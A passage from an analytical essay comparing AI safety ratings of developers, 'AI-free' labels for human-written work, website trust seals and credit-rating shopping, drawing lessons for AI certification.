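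In a hypothetical example, two raters, Alder and Birch, score the same AI developer out of 100. Alder bases its testing score on the number of tests the developer reports, while Birch asks experts whether the tests were hard enough.

| Criterion | Alder's score | Alder's weight | Birch's score | Birch's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | 80 | 60% | 60 | 40% |
| Whistleblower protection | 40 | 40% | 40 | 40% |
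| User privacy | not covered | none | 20 | 20% |
| **Total** | **64** | | **44** | |

Alder's total is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64. Birch's is 0.4 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 + 0.2 × 20 = 44. To explain the gap of 20 points, change Birch's method into Alder's one step at a time:

1. Scope: Birch drops privacy, and its other two criteria now count for half each. Its total rises to 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 50, so scope explains 6 points.
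2. Measurement: Birch accepts Alder's 80 for testing. The total rises to 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60, so measurement explains 10 points.
3. Weight: Birch adopts Alder's weights of 60 and 40 per cent. The total reaches 64, so weight explains the last 4 points.

The order of the steps affects the answer. If Birch had corrected its testing score before dropping privacy, measurement and scope would have explained 8 points each. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon applied a more elaborate calculation to hundreds of companies, but any such split depends partly on the method.

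A reader can deal with some of these differences without help. Someone who cares about privacy can use Birch, and someone who dislikes both sets of weights can apply their own to the published scores. The disagreement over testing is harder to settle, because the reader would have to know whether the tests were any good, and they wanted a rater to judge that for them.

Much of the difference between OpenAI's two ratings comes from what each group assessed. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because the company runs a broad set of tests for dangerous abilities and invites varied outside testers. The Youth AI Safety Institute checked whether ChatGPT notices that a teenager needs help. A company can do well on the first assessment and badly on the second, so both ratings may be right.

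Grades also depend on how raters combine their scores. The Future of Life Institute averages its six domains, so Anthropic's B+ for information sharing helps offset its D+ for existential safety. If the lowest domain score set the grade, which is closer to how Common Sense treats severe harms, Anthropic and OpenAI would both get a D+.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found a "rater effect": a rater with a good opinion of a company overall tended to score it well on particular categories too. The same could happen with AI ratings, because the experts already have opinions about the well-known companies they judge. Anthropic leads five of the institute's six domains. It may have earned all five, but a general impression of Anthropic as the careful company could produce the same pattern. Removing the companies' names from the evidence before experts grade it could help show whether this is happening,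 though the documents would often reveal the company anyway.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI disputed in detail the test that gave it a bad grade. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), the company said it welcomed rigorous independent evaluation but did not believe the testing accurately reflected how its protections work in practice.

The most serious dispute is about alerts to parents. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, sometimes for up to an hour, and no alert arrived. OpenAI says much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The Youth AI Safety Institute did receive alerts for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics, and concluded that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. But those accounts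 would also have had time to finish linking, so the result fits OpenAI's explanation too. Testers could find out which explanation is right by linking a new account and waiting a few days before mentioning suicide.

OpenAI's answer on crisis referrals is weaker. It says its own larger-scale data show that users under 18 saw helpline information more often during the test period. Even if that is true, ChatGPT could still have missed a quarter of the teenagers who needed it. However, the testers decided for themselves when a referral was warranted, and OpenAI might reasonably use a different standard.

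Two other disagreements are about what the product should do. Teenagers can leave study mode even when their parents have scheduled it. Common Sense counts this as a failure, but OpenAI told Fried that it chose a flexible design after consulting education experts and teenagers. Testers who had registered as adults repeatedly told ChatGPT that they were 13, but it never moved them to the teenage version. OpenAI replied that it deliberately relies on several signals, can take up to two weeks to estimate someone's age, and adds some protections in the meantime. Because the two sides agree on most of what happened, more testing would not settle their disagreement about what parents are entitled to expect.

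Common Sense had procedures for such disputes. As the Youth AI Safety Institute describes them, its staff ask the company for information before testing and show it the findings before publication. They consider factual corrections but do not let the company edit or approve the result, and no outside body hears appeals.

### The claim to standing

No law gives these groups a role, so their standing has to come from competence, independence and acceptance. They are clearly more independent than an auditor whom the company pays. A developer cannot dismiss them, narrow their scope, withhold their report, or pay several raters and publish only the best result. Under the White House accord, an auditor's findings go to the company's board, but these groups publish theirs, so anyone can read why Mistral came last.

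Their main weakness is limited access to the companies they grade. The Future of Life Institute admits it cannot verify individual companies' claims and must assume official reports are truthful. It cannot assess how well a company protects its models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this. It also has difficulty telling whether a company that discloses little is actually doing little. A developer could therefore raise its grade by publishing more documents and changing nothing else. Common Sense partly avoids this problem by testing the product itself, but it tests only as a customer would and cannot see why an alert failed to arrive.

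Some of the rated companies cooperate, which is a limited form of acceptance. Five of the nine answered the Future of Life Institute's 35-question survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered the previous edition's. For the transparency index, Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies wrote their own reports and the researchers wrote the other six. Anthropic answered the survey but left its transparency report to the researchers, so even a company that does well in these ratings doesn't cooperate fully with all of them.

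An accreditor can suspend a testing laboratory, but nobody can discipline these raters, because they hold no accreditation. If a rater makes a serious mistake, the company can complain in public, and other researchers can repeat the test if the rater has published enough detail. Journalists could also check the work, since the public mostly learns of the grades through them. But a newspaper has only a day or two to cover a long report, and a failing grade makes a better story than a technical dispute, such as one over how long two accounts take to link.

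Donors can withdraw their money, but accuracy may not be their main concern. A donor who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe might be happy with grades that are too harsh, just as a company would be happy with grades that are too generous. Anyone relying on these ratings should look for results that must have disappointed the rater's own supporters, such as Common Sense's verdict on ChatGPT.

### Proposals for one scale

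Several proposals would replace the competing grades with a common scale. An article in ProMarket, an economics publication, recommends a voluntary system like the film ratings of the Motion Picture Association, the American studios' trade body. Developers could submit their systems to an independent assessor and receive a rating such as "child-safe" or "mental-health appropriate". In the 1960s local cinemas enforced vague and differing moral codes, and the studios responded with a single set of ratings that parents could understand. The article argues that AI companies face a similar patchwork of state laws, which costs small companies most.

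Film raters can watch everything an audience will see, but a chatbot gives different answers to different teenagers, and its maker can change it a week after it is rated. An AI rating would therefore need repeated testing and an expiry date, and it would still rest on a sample of conversations. The article does say that ratings should change as models improve.

The proposal would put a council of developers, regulators, consumer groups and academics in charge of the scale. Members would serve short, staggered terms, and state attorneys general would pursue companies that misrepresented their ratings. The proposed council is modeled on the Forest Stewardship Council, which divides votes equally among industry, environmental and community groups. The article credits this structure with keeping the forest council credible for three decades. It does not mention that the timber industry set up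 a rival standard, which AI companies could also do if a voluntary scale proved too strict.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would give the task to the US government instead. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as they already do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Independent examiners would then check the safeguards from inside the companies.

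Either scheme could settle scope and weight by having everyone use the same criteria and count them in the same way. Differences in measurement, the largest source of disagreement in the ESG study, would remain. Two assessors with the same definition of "child-safe" could still disagree about whether ChatGPT should have offered a helpline number. If only one body did the assessing, there would be no second rating to reveal such disagreements, and the body's mistakes would be harder to notice. The government's hazard levels would also cover only weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, so parents choosing a chatbot would still need a different rating.

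## Competing "AI-free" labels

Writers, musicians and publishers have begun to label work made without AI, so that buyers can tell it from AI-generated work. In March 2026 BBC News found at least eight initiatives offering such marks, with wording such as "Proudly Human" or "No AI Was Used", according to PetaPixel's *The Race to Find a Universal ‘No AI’ Logo is On* (2026). Amna Khan, a consumer expert at Manchester Metropolitan University, told the BBC that competing definitions were confusing people and that trust required a universal one. The AI researcher Sasha Luccioni doubted that a simple definition was possible, because so much ordinary software now contains AI. She preferred a graded system to a yes-or-no label.

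"AI-free" labels describe human work rather than AI systems, but they raise the question of standing especially clearly. Anyone can design a badge, and a reader has almost no way to check whether a finished novel was written without AI.

### What four of the marks mean

The best-established scheme for books is Human Authored, which belongs to the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation. According to the Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, an author proves their identity, signs a licence promising that AI generated no more than a trivial amount of the text, and receives a registration number that readers can look up. The Guild does not examine the book, because it knows of no truly reliable test for AI-generated writing. Although the Guild calls this certification, its mark is based on the author's own declaration.

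Proudly Human, an Australian company led by the country's former chief scientist Alan Finkel, examines the text. In *My Certified Organic, Biodynamic, Wildcrafted, Cold-pressed, Unfiltered Novel*, Schwartz (2026) visited the company's office, where Finkel would not explain the method in case people learned to game it. By August he was willing to say that the company used four or five AI detectors and averaged their results in its own way, according to The Next Web's *To prove the anti-AI Pope’s words were human, his camp used AI*.

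Books By People, a British start-up, works through publishers. Its *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World* describes a short review of how the author created the book, the history of the manuscript and what the company calls signature analysis. Not By AI, one of the oldest badges, was originally open to texts with less than 10 per cent AI output (Willison, 2023, *Not By AI*). Its makers told Website Planet that they ask free users for a pledge instead of vetting their content.

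| Scheme | What the mark means | What the scheme checks | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Authored (US) | AI generated no more than a trifling amount of the text | The author's identity | Free for Guild members, $10 a title for others |
| Proudly Human | AI wrote neither the first draft nor any sentence | The author's identity and the text | $99 |
| Books By People | A person wrote the book | The writing process and manuscript | Part of a publisher's membership |
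| Not By AI | AI output is below 10 per cent (2023 rule) | Nothing, for free users | Free and paid versions |

The 10 per cent rule would have let a machine write almost 30 pages of a 300-page book. A book with that much machine-written text could not honestly carry either of the first two marks.

The schemes also treat a false claim differently. A writer who lies to the Authors Guild breaks a contract, infringes a trademark and may be committing fraud, and the Guild threatens takedowns and significant damages. The Guild rejects the criticism that this is merely an honour system, saying that publishers also rely on authors' signed promises that their work is original. The comparison is only partly fair, because a publisher that discovers a lie can sue for breach of contract, while a reader stands to lose only the price of a paperback and depends on the Guild to act.

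The Guild also has to find authors who lie about using AI. It has no reliable test, so it depends on monitoring and tips from readers, although a lawsuit could force an author to hand over drafts and chat records. The Guild expects enforcement costs to easily reach six figures. At $10 a title, it would need 10,000 paying registrations to raise $100,000.

Proudly Human deals with the problem earlier, by refusing to certify texts that fail, though the author can appeal. Finkel and his chief executive are confident that their method is right 99 per cent of the time. Even at that rate, if 1,000 authors applied and 20 of them had let AI write their books, the method would catch nearly all of the 20 but also flag about 10 of the 980 honest authors, who would make up a third of those refused. Outsiders could check the 99 per cent figure without knowing the method, by submitting texts whose origin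 they know. Finkel told Schwartz about a philosopher who had done this with one essay of his own and one by the AI model Claude, and Proudly Human correctly identified the AI essay. Two essays are far too few to establish an error rate, and submitting a hundred would cost $9,900.

Proudly Human's best-known customer is Pope Leo XIV. In May 2026 he published an encyclical warning of the dangers of AI. A researcher, Linch Zhang, argued that AI had written parts of it, and the detector Pangram flagged some passages, though nobody proved the charge. Proudly Human later certified *Maps of Hope*, a collection of the Pope's reflections on education and AI. The certificate can reassure people about the encyclical too, but it covers only the collection and does not settle the dispute.

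John Degen, who helped set up a Canadian scheme, thinks critics care too much about proof. In *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026), he complains of a "gotcha" trend in which people secretly feed other writers' work into detectors and denounce them if the result is less than perfect. A label based on a promise at least spares honest authors from a detector's mistakes and lets them state publicly that the work is theirs, but it does much less for a reader who doubts them.

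### More members, and more labels

Since March, Human Authored has become something like a common label for books in English. By then more than 3,000 American authors had registered 5,000 titles, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*, and the Authors Guild was opening the scheme to non-members. The UK's Society of Authors launched its own version that month. Dillon (2026) reported in *Human Authored* that the UK scheme had over 1,400 authors and more than 2,000 books in September, and described efforts to persuade writers' organisations in other countries to join. In November the Writers' Union of Canada opened the label to its almost 3,000 members (Entangled Text, *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels*, 2026).

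The three organisations use the same name but apply different rules. A novelist who asks a chatbot to invent the characters and outline the plot, then writes every sentence herself, qualifies for the Writers' Union of Canada's *Human Authored Program*, which accepts AI for brainstorming and outlining as long as it generates none of the text. The Authors Guild allows AI outlining only at a very high level and considers AI-developed plots and characters to be outside the spirit of the mark. A reader in Seattle who finds the Canadian edition in a shop has no reason to suspect that the rules differ.

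New labels keep appearing, though VerifiedHuman already describes itself as the global standard. In April, an American company launched a label whose name differs from the Guild's by three words (Get News, *Master Book Builders Introduces Its “Human Authored, Edited, and Designed” Label*, 2026). In music, the Musical Form Institute's *Certificate of Embodied Production* (2026) excludes generative AI, pitch correction, and software that corrects a performer's timing, so many pop records from before the AI boom would not qualify.

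Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, announced in November that it might be the first news outlet independently verified as human-made. *Press Gazette says it may be first verified 'human-made' news outlet* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the verifier, Made by Humans, is a joint venture between Press Gazette and a company called Flip-Pay. Because Press Gazette part-owns its verifier, this is not a third-party assessment, though the tool may well be good. It uses outside detection technology, including Pangram, and grades each item as AI-generated, AI-assisted or human-made, according to AOP's *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool*.

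Entangled Text reports that Austrian publishers rejected an AI-free sticker as unworkable and instead adopted a model contract that requires authors to disclose AI use, while Belgian publishers were still considering a mark. With such a contract, the publisher learns how the author worked while drafts and correspondence still exist, but readers see nothing on the cover.

A summary in Alliance Lab's *Labelling Human Work in the Face of the AI Flow* (2026) mentions concern in the Global South that other countries will set the standards for local work, and that the means of verification are unevenly available. A Nigerian novelist published only in Lagos, for example, cannot get the American Human Authored mark, which is limited to books published in the United States. If readers come to expect such a mark, they may suspect her book because it has none.

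### What happened when ecolabels multiplied

Environmental labels have multiplied in the same way, on a much larger scale. The Ecolabel Index, an online directory, lists 456 labels in 199 countries. The European Commission counted 230 sustainability labels and 100 green energy labels in the EU, and found that half of all green labels had weak or non-existent verification.

More labels don't necessarily give shoppers more information. In *Label Confusion* (2011), the economists Rick Harbaugh, John Maxwell and Beatrice Roussillon modelled shoppers who see a label but are unsure how strict it is. When a product with a poor reputation carries the label, shoppers reasonably conclude that the label must be easy to get. With many labels available, they also suspect that the company has picked a lenient one. Honest companies then gain less from meeting a strict standard, because shoppers can't tell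 that it is strict.

Competition between labels can do harm even when every label is accurate and shoppers know what each one means. Carolyn Fischer and Thomas Lyon, in *Competing Environmental Labels* (2014), modelled a market with two possible labels. A campaign group sets its standard to do the most good for the environment, while an industry association sets one to suit its members. The industry label can benefit the environment by attracting companies that would never have met the campaign group's stricter standard, but it can also do harm by drawing away companies that otherwise would have met it.

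A made-up example shows how the two effects compete. Ten timber companies each own a forest. The campaigners' label requires a company to protect 40 hectares, and five companies join, protecting 200 hectares in all. The industry then offers a label that requires only 15 hectares.

| What happens | Companies with the strict label | Companies with the industry label | Hectares protected |
|---|---|---|---|
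| Strict label only | 5 | 0 | 200 |
| The other five join the industry label | 5 | 5 | 275 |
| Three companies also switch from the strict label | 2 | 8 | 200 |
| A fourth company switches | 1 | 9 | 175 |

By the last row, every company has a label, but the forests are worse off than when half the companies had none. Something similar could happen with books if authors who would have written every page themselves decided that a more permissive badge was good enough for their readers.

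European forest owners founded a rival to the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1999. Now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), it endorses national schemes instead of applying one set of global principles. PEFC covers considerably more forest than the FSC, which fits the prediction that many companies will choose a standard closer to what they already do.

However, the industry's schemes raised their standards over time. In *Comparing Forest Certification Schemes* (2010), the sociologist Christine Overdevest argued that public comparisons with the FSC pushed them to do so. The Sustainable Forestry Initiative, an American industry programme that later joined PEFC, began under a trade association's control and without compulsory outside audits. It then introduced independent audits and a separate board. The FSC also made concessions, such as allowing its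 label on products that mix certified wood with other material, which helped paper makers take part.

The forest case therefore supports both sides. Competition gave companies an easier option, but it also led that option to improve, because campaigners knew the rules well enough to compare them and large retailers cared about the result. Anyone can also compare the written rules of AI-free labels. Comparing how well the schemes enforce them is much harder than in forestry, where an auditor can count stumps, because a finished novel bears no reliable trace of how its author wrote it.

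A large retailer could still create some of the same pressure by deciding which marks to display. Books By People already lets publishers include a book's certification in the data they send to shops. Hypebot's *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (2026) similarly argues for a neutral standard in music and disclosures that distributors enforce.

### Why untrustworthy websites sought a seal

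A label with weak checks can be worse than useless, because it may attract the people buyers want to avoid. The clearest evidence comes from TRUSTe, an American company whose seal indicated that a website met its privacy standards. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

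Benjamin Edelman, an economist at Harvard Business School, compared TRUSTe's list of certified sites with results from SiteAdvisor, a service whose robots checked downloads for spyware and gave sites single-use email addresses to see which ones sent spam. The sample contained more than 500,000 popular websites. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that 5.4 per cent of sites with the TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the rest. Edelman discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

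The difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites. This suggests that it doesn't arise merely because certified sites tend to be businesses with downloads and email forms, which give them more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests than simple personal pages have.

His explanation is adverse selection, in which an offer open to everyone appeals most to the worst candidates. It works in stages:

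1. Visitors see the seal on many honest sites and learn to trust it.
2. A famous shop gains little from the seal, because people trust it anyway. An unknown site that plans to install spyware gains a lot.
3. The certifier checks little, so the seal costs the dishonest site about as much as it costs an honest one.
4. Dishonest sites therefore apply at a higher rate, and their share among certified sites rises above their share elsewhere.

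Suppose that 200 of 10,000 websites are dishonest, and that one in ten honest sites (980) and one in four dishonest sites (50) apply for a seal. If the certifier accepts every applicant, 4.9 per cent of certified sites are dishonest, compared with 1.7 per cent of the others, so a visitor would be safer choosing a site without the seal.

Better checks can reverse this. If the certifier turns away 30 of the 50 dishonest applicants and no honest ones, it certifies 1,000 sites, of which 20 are dishonest. The 9,000 uncertified sites include 180 dishonest ones. Both shares are 2 per cent, so visitors learn nothing from the seal about a site's honesty. Certified sites are more likely to be honest than uncertified ones only if the certifier catches more than 30 dishonest applicants.

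TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, replying that on average 12 per cent of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. These figures don't settle the matter because they don't show which applicants were rejected. In the example, rejecting 12 per cent of applicants at random would leave the dishonest share at 4.9 per cent, but rejecting just 3 per cent, all of them dishonest, would lower it to 2 per cent. TRUSTe also based its standards on informed choice about personal data, so a site could perhaps meet them by disclosing an unpleasant practice instead of ending it.

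The way certifiers were paid probably made strict checks less likely. Edelman (2006) pointed out that a certifier paid only when it issues a certificate has little reason to write tough rules. In 2014 TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it promised.

A rival seal from BBBOnline, run by the Better Business Bureau, did better. Its requirements were somewhat stricter, and Edelman found that it had some positive value, though not much. A label could still be useful when it had competitors, but visitors had to know which one to trust.

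AI-free labels meet some of the conditions for adverse selection. Margaret Atwood does not need a badge to persuade anyone that she writes her own novels, while someone who generates thrillers with AI has a good deal to gain from one. Some badges are also very easy to get. *HUMN-1 Certification badge*, from the AI-detection company Winston AI, advertises a website certificate that takes only a few minutes to get.

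The Authors Guild doesn't read the books it certifies as Human Authored, but the label has some protection against misuse. Authors can certify only ten titles a year without special permission, a limit that hardly affects a novelist but would ruin a business that depends on volume. Identity checks make it harder to return under another name, and the threat of a lawsuit deters liars more than honest authors. The British and Canadian schemes admit only members of their organisations. These measures may keep out mass producers, but they do little to stop an established writer from using a chatbot to finish a chapter on deadline.

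Researchers could repeat Edelman's study with books by running a detector over a few thousand labelled titles and a similar group of unlabelled ones. The detector's mistakes would matter less than when it is used to judge a single author. If it wrongly flagged 2 per cent of human writing in both groups, those errors would not explain a large difference between the groups.

### The European rule on sustainability labels

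EU Directive 2024/825, which has applied since 27 September 2026, bars companies from displaying a sustainability label to consumers unless a public authority established it or it is based on a certification scheme. The scheme must publish its requirements, consult experts and stakeholders in developing them, accept every company able to comply, and withdraw the label from companies that break the rules. A competent third party, independent of both the company and the scheme's owner, must monitor compliance.

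The directive covers labels that promote environmental or social characteristics. An AI-free mark that advertised fair treatment of writers might conceivably count as social, but one that only states who wrote a book probably would not. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, has required disclosure of some AI-made content since August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The new AI labelling rules for deployers in the advertising supply chain* (2026) explains that the duty covers deepfakes, and text published without human review or editorial control to inform the public on matters of public interest. An ordinary AI-generated romance novel falls outside this duty.

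If the EU extended the directive's test to AI-free labels, most current ones would have trouble meeting it. Human Authored has no outside body monitoring whether authors keep their promises, and its British and Canadian branches are closed to non-members. Proudly Human examines texts, but it owns the scheme it applies, so another body would have to do the monitoring. Badges based only on a pledge would no longer be allowed.

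Requiring independent monitoring would remove some worthless badges, and perhaps some useful ones too. Monitoring might cost several hundred dollars a book, more than many self-published authors earn from one, so the mark could end up mainly on books from large publishers. Monitors would also struggle to verify that a book was written without AI, which is why the Authors Guild relies on authors' promises. They could ask for drafts and notes, but a dishonest author could produce those with AI too. A milder rule would suit these labels better. It would let authors display a mark that says "declared by the author" and reserve the word "certified" for work that somebody independent has examined.

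The directive's test suits labels on AI systems better, because an assessor can run the system and measure what it does. The maker of Sift, the program that ranks job applicants, could no longer award itself a badge for fairness. It would have to join a scheme with public rules and an independent monitor. But the directive doesn't set a minimum standard for those rules, so a lenient scheme could still qualify.

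## Credit ratings and the practice of shopping for a good one

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The grades run from AAA, for the safest borrowers, to D, for those in default. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch issue most of them. Credit ratings are a useful comparison for AI certification because borrowers eventually repay or default, so researchers can check whether the raters were right. They also show what can happen when the party being assessed chooses and pays the assessor.

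### Who pays, and who has to buy

Rating agencies once charged the investors who used their ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011) explain in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that this model depended on stopping customers from sharing the ratings they bought, and that it ended in the early 1970s as cheap photocopying spread. Under today's issuer-pays model, the borrower who issues the bond pays the agency, and investors read the rating free. In 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425 per cent of the amount borrowed for most bonds, with a minimum of $67,500, so a $500 million bond could bring in $212,500. Investors want accurate ratings, but borrowers want high ones because they reduce the interest on the bond.

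American rules also gave some agencies a guaranteed market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, designated certain firms as Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations, and other rules then relied on their ratings. The capital that a bank or insurer had to set aside for a bond depended on the bond's rating, and some insurers could hold only bonds rated BBB or better, known as investment grade. A retailer that wanted to borrow from those insurers therefore needed a rating from a designated agency, even if both sides thought the agency's work was poor. By 2008 the SEC had designated ten agencies, but three of them had more than 90 per cent of the market. Paul Atkins, then an SEC commissioner, called the limit on competition an unintended consequence of the SEC's approach.

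Designation did not ensure good ratings. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the major agencies gave AAA ratings to trillions of dollars of complex securities, and banks had to write off huge sums when such securities collapsed in value (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, 2013). Banks and pension funds had relied on the agencies' ratings partly because the state had given the agencies as much legal standing as it could. A law that required AI developers to buy audits from a short list of approved firms could create the same guaranteed demand, so approval would have to depend on how accurate the firms' past verdicts had proved.

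Designating one agency can change how a competitor rates. The Japanese agency JCR gained the American designation in 2007, and S&P's ratings of Japanese companies then rose relative to its ratings in other countries, according to research summarised by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2023). The researchers attribute the rise to S&P's loss of market power in Japan. They also found that the big global agencies rate more strictly where they have more market power.

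### The best of several honest ratings

Ratings can become inflated even if every rater is honest, as the economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in 2009. Any assessment contains some error, so a borrower that collects several ratings and publishes only the highest will tend to publish one that is too high.

Suppose that Sift, the program that ranks job applicants, has a true quality of 60 out of 100. Each assessor's score contains an independent error that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of scores fall between 50 and 70. One score is right on average. If Sift's maker buys two and publishes the higher, the expected result follows in three steps:

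1. The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average is 60 in expectation.
2. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of 10 × √2, or about 14.1. The average size of the gap, ignoring its sign, is 14.1 × √(2/π), or about 11.3.
3. Half of 11.3 is about 5.6, so the expected published score is 65.6.

More attempts raise the score further, though each adds less than the last. They also raise the chance of reaching a pass mark, which matters for certificates. The last column of the table assumes a pass mark of 70, which Sift does not deserve to reach.

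| Ratings bought | Expected best score | Chance that at least one reaches 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 16% |
| 2 | 65.6 | 29% |
| 3 | 68.5 | 40% |
| 5 | 71.6 | 58% |
| 10 | 75.4 | 82% |

Shopping can also reverse the ranking of two products. A rival program with a true quality of 50 would score 61.6 on average with five attempts, while Sift would average 60 with one. Customers would then tend to buy the worse program, and Sift's maker would have reason to start shopping too.

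The gain depends on how noisy the assessments are. If the standard deviation were 2 instead of 10, the best of five would average only 62.3. The gain also shrinks when assessors share errors, because switching assessors doesn't change a shared error. If half the variance came from an error common to all five assessors, their best score would average 68.2. Skreta and Veldkamp predicted more shopping for more complex assets, which are harder to rate consistently. This is worrying for AI, because two competent assessors may easily choose different tests.

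To shop for a good result, a company must also be able to choose its assessor and keep bad results private. Makers of medical devices, for example, can choose among the EU's notified bodies.

### Raters who inflate to win business

Agencies may also understate risk to attract business, which Griffin and his co-authors call "catering". *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a market in which agencies may do this, issuers can choose to buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value.

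An assessor might score Sift at 60 and then hear that a competitor will probably give it 72. If the assessor raises its score to 72 to keep the customer, Sift's maker has no bad result to hide. If five assessors all did this, they would appear to agree, and a buyer who saw all five reports would be more confident in the wrong score.

Concern for their reputation is supposed to keep agencies from catering, since an agency that sells inflated ratings may eventually lose investors' trust and then its customers. In June 2007, according to an analyst at the investment bank Bear Stearns, S&P claimed that "reputation is more important than revenues". But an agency collects its fee right away, while a company may not default until many years after the agency first rates its bonds. Reputation may restrain AI auditors even less. If an auditor wrongly concludes that a developer's safeguards would stop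 a terrorist, nobody may discover the mistake until a terrorist tries to get past them.

### Fitch's growth in corporate bonds

Regulators and politicians had long hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this by studying the growth of Fitch, which had been much smaller than Moody's and S&P until a merger in 1997 and two acquisitions in 2000. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007. Its share grew unevenly across industries. Between the first and second halves of the study period (1995–2006), it rose from 17 to 42 per cent in real estate but only from 12 to 15 per cent in transport. Becker and Milbourn could therefore compare how Moody's and S&P's ratings changed in industries where Fitch's share had grown a lot and in industries where it had grown little.

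Ratings rose where competition increased. When Fitch's market share rose by 14 percentage points (one standard deviation), ratings rose by the equivalent of one company in five moving up a step, for example from A- to A. In a stricter comparison that followed the same companies over time and controlled for their finances, the figure was about one in nine, and the statistical evidence was weaker. The effect was larger for companies with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating.

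The ratings became less informative as well as higher. Higher ratings alone might do little harm if investors adjusted for them. In one test, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P had rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it had rated investment grade. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Moody's and S&P's ratings were then also less closely related to the interest rates that bond buyers demanded.

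Becker and Milbourn do not think shopping explains this. Moody's and S&P rate almost every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the borrower pays, so a company can't suppress a bad rating by either agency. Companies whose bonds had low ratings from these two were somewhat more likely to ask Fitch for a third opinion, but this would make Moody's and S&P's ratings look lower where Fitch was common, not higher. Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, and so weakened its incentive to protect that reputation.

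Fitch did not enter industries at random, so something else about an industry could have both attracted Fitch and raised ratings, making competition look responsible. Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had grown faster in industries with more borrowing or higher profits, and found that it had not. They also tried predicting its growth from its position in 1995, before most of the changes. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined Fitch's growth, used another method to control for unobserved differences between industries, and found no relation between its market share and ratings. That result casts serious doubt on the claim that competition inflated ratings, though it does not by itself explain why ratings predicted defaults less well.

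Results for government debt are mixed too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined country ratings from 2000 to 2016 and found that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. Becker and Milbourn cite research showing that insurance ratings became more informative when S&P entered a market previously served by a single agency. The evidence does not support a general rule that more raters mean worse ratings, but it gives no reason to expect that simply adding AI auditors will improve audits.

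### Shopping or catering before the financial crisis

Griffin and colleagues studied collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), the securities at the centre of the crisis. A CDO pools many loans or bonds and divides the repayments into slices called tranches. Holders of the top tranche are paid first, so they lose money only if a large part of the pool fails. Banks wanted the agencies to rate as much of each deal as possible AAA. Before the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, a bank that received an unwelcome opinion could pay the agency a small fee to break the contract and keep the opinion hidden.

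The study covered 2,790 CDOs from 1997 to 2007, with AAA tranches worth $1.8 trillion. If banks had shopped among honest agencies, a deal with AAA ratings from both Moody's and S&P should have been safer than a deal with only one, which the other agency might have declined to rate AAA. Investors seem to have believed this, because in the sample with the best price data they accepted an interest rate about 0.04 percentage points lower on deals with both ratings. On a typical AAA tranche of $547 million, the lower rate was worth about $1.5 million to the bank, three times the usual rating fee.

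The investors were wrong. The odds of a formal default event were about one-third as high for deals rated by only one of the two agencies as for deals rated by both. Earlier research on a smaller group of securities had found that two ratings were a good sign, but Griffin and colleagues point out that its data stopped in January 2008, before the worst downgrades.

Griffin and colleagues collected the assumptions that both agencies had made about 716 deals to find out why the second rating was no help. The agencies often disagreed about how likely the loans were to default, and still more about how likely they were to default together. When the researchers put both sets of assumptions into the same model, the share of a deal that qualified as AAA differed by six percentage points on average. Yet the published ratings hardly ever differed. In the larger sample, among tranches that both agencies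 had rated and at least one had rated AAA, 96 per cent by value had AAA ratings from both.

The agencies had narrowed the gap between their models with adjustments made outside them. If a bank could label 80 per cent of a deal AAA under Moody's model but only 70 per cent under S&P's, S&P added about seven percentage points on average. When Moody's model was stricter by the same amount, Moody's added about 3.5 points.

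Deals with large upward adjustments did worse later, which should not have happened if the agencies had good reasons to depart from their models, such as an unusually skilled manager. When S&P's adjustment was one standard deviation larger, the odds that it would later downgrade the deal were 93 per cent higher in one comparison. The agencies also seem to have returned to their original opinions, since S&P later made deeper cuts than Moody's to deals whose loans it had judged riskier at the start. Investors had received no extra interest on deals with large adjustments, which suggests that they did not know about the adjustments.

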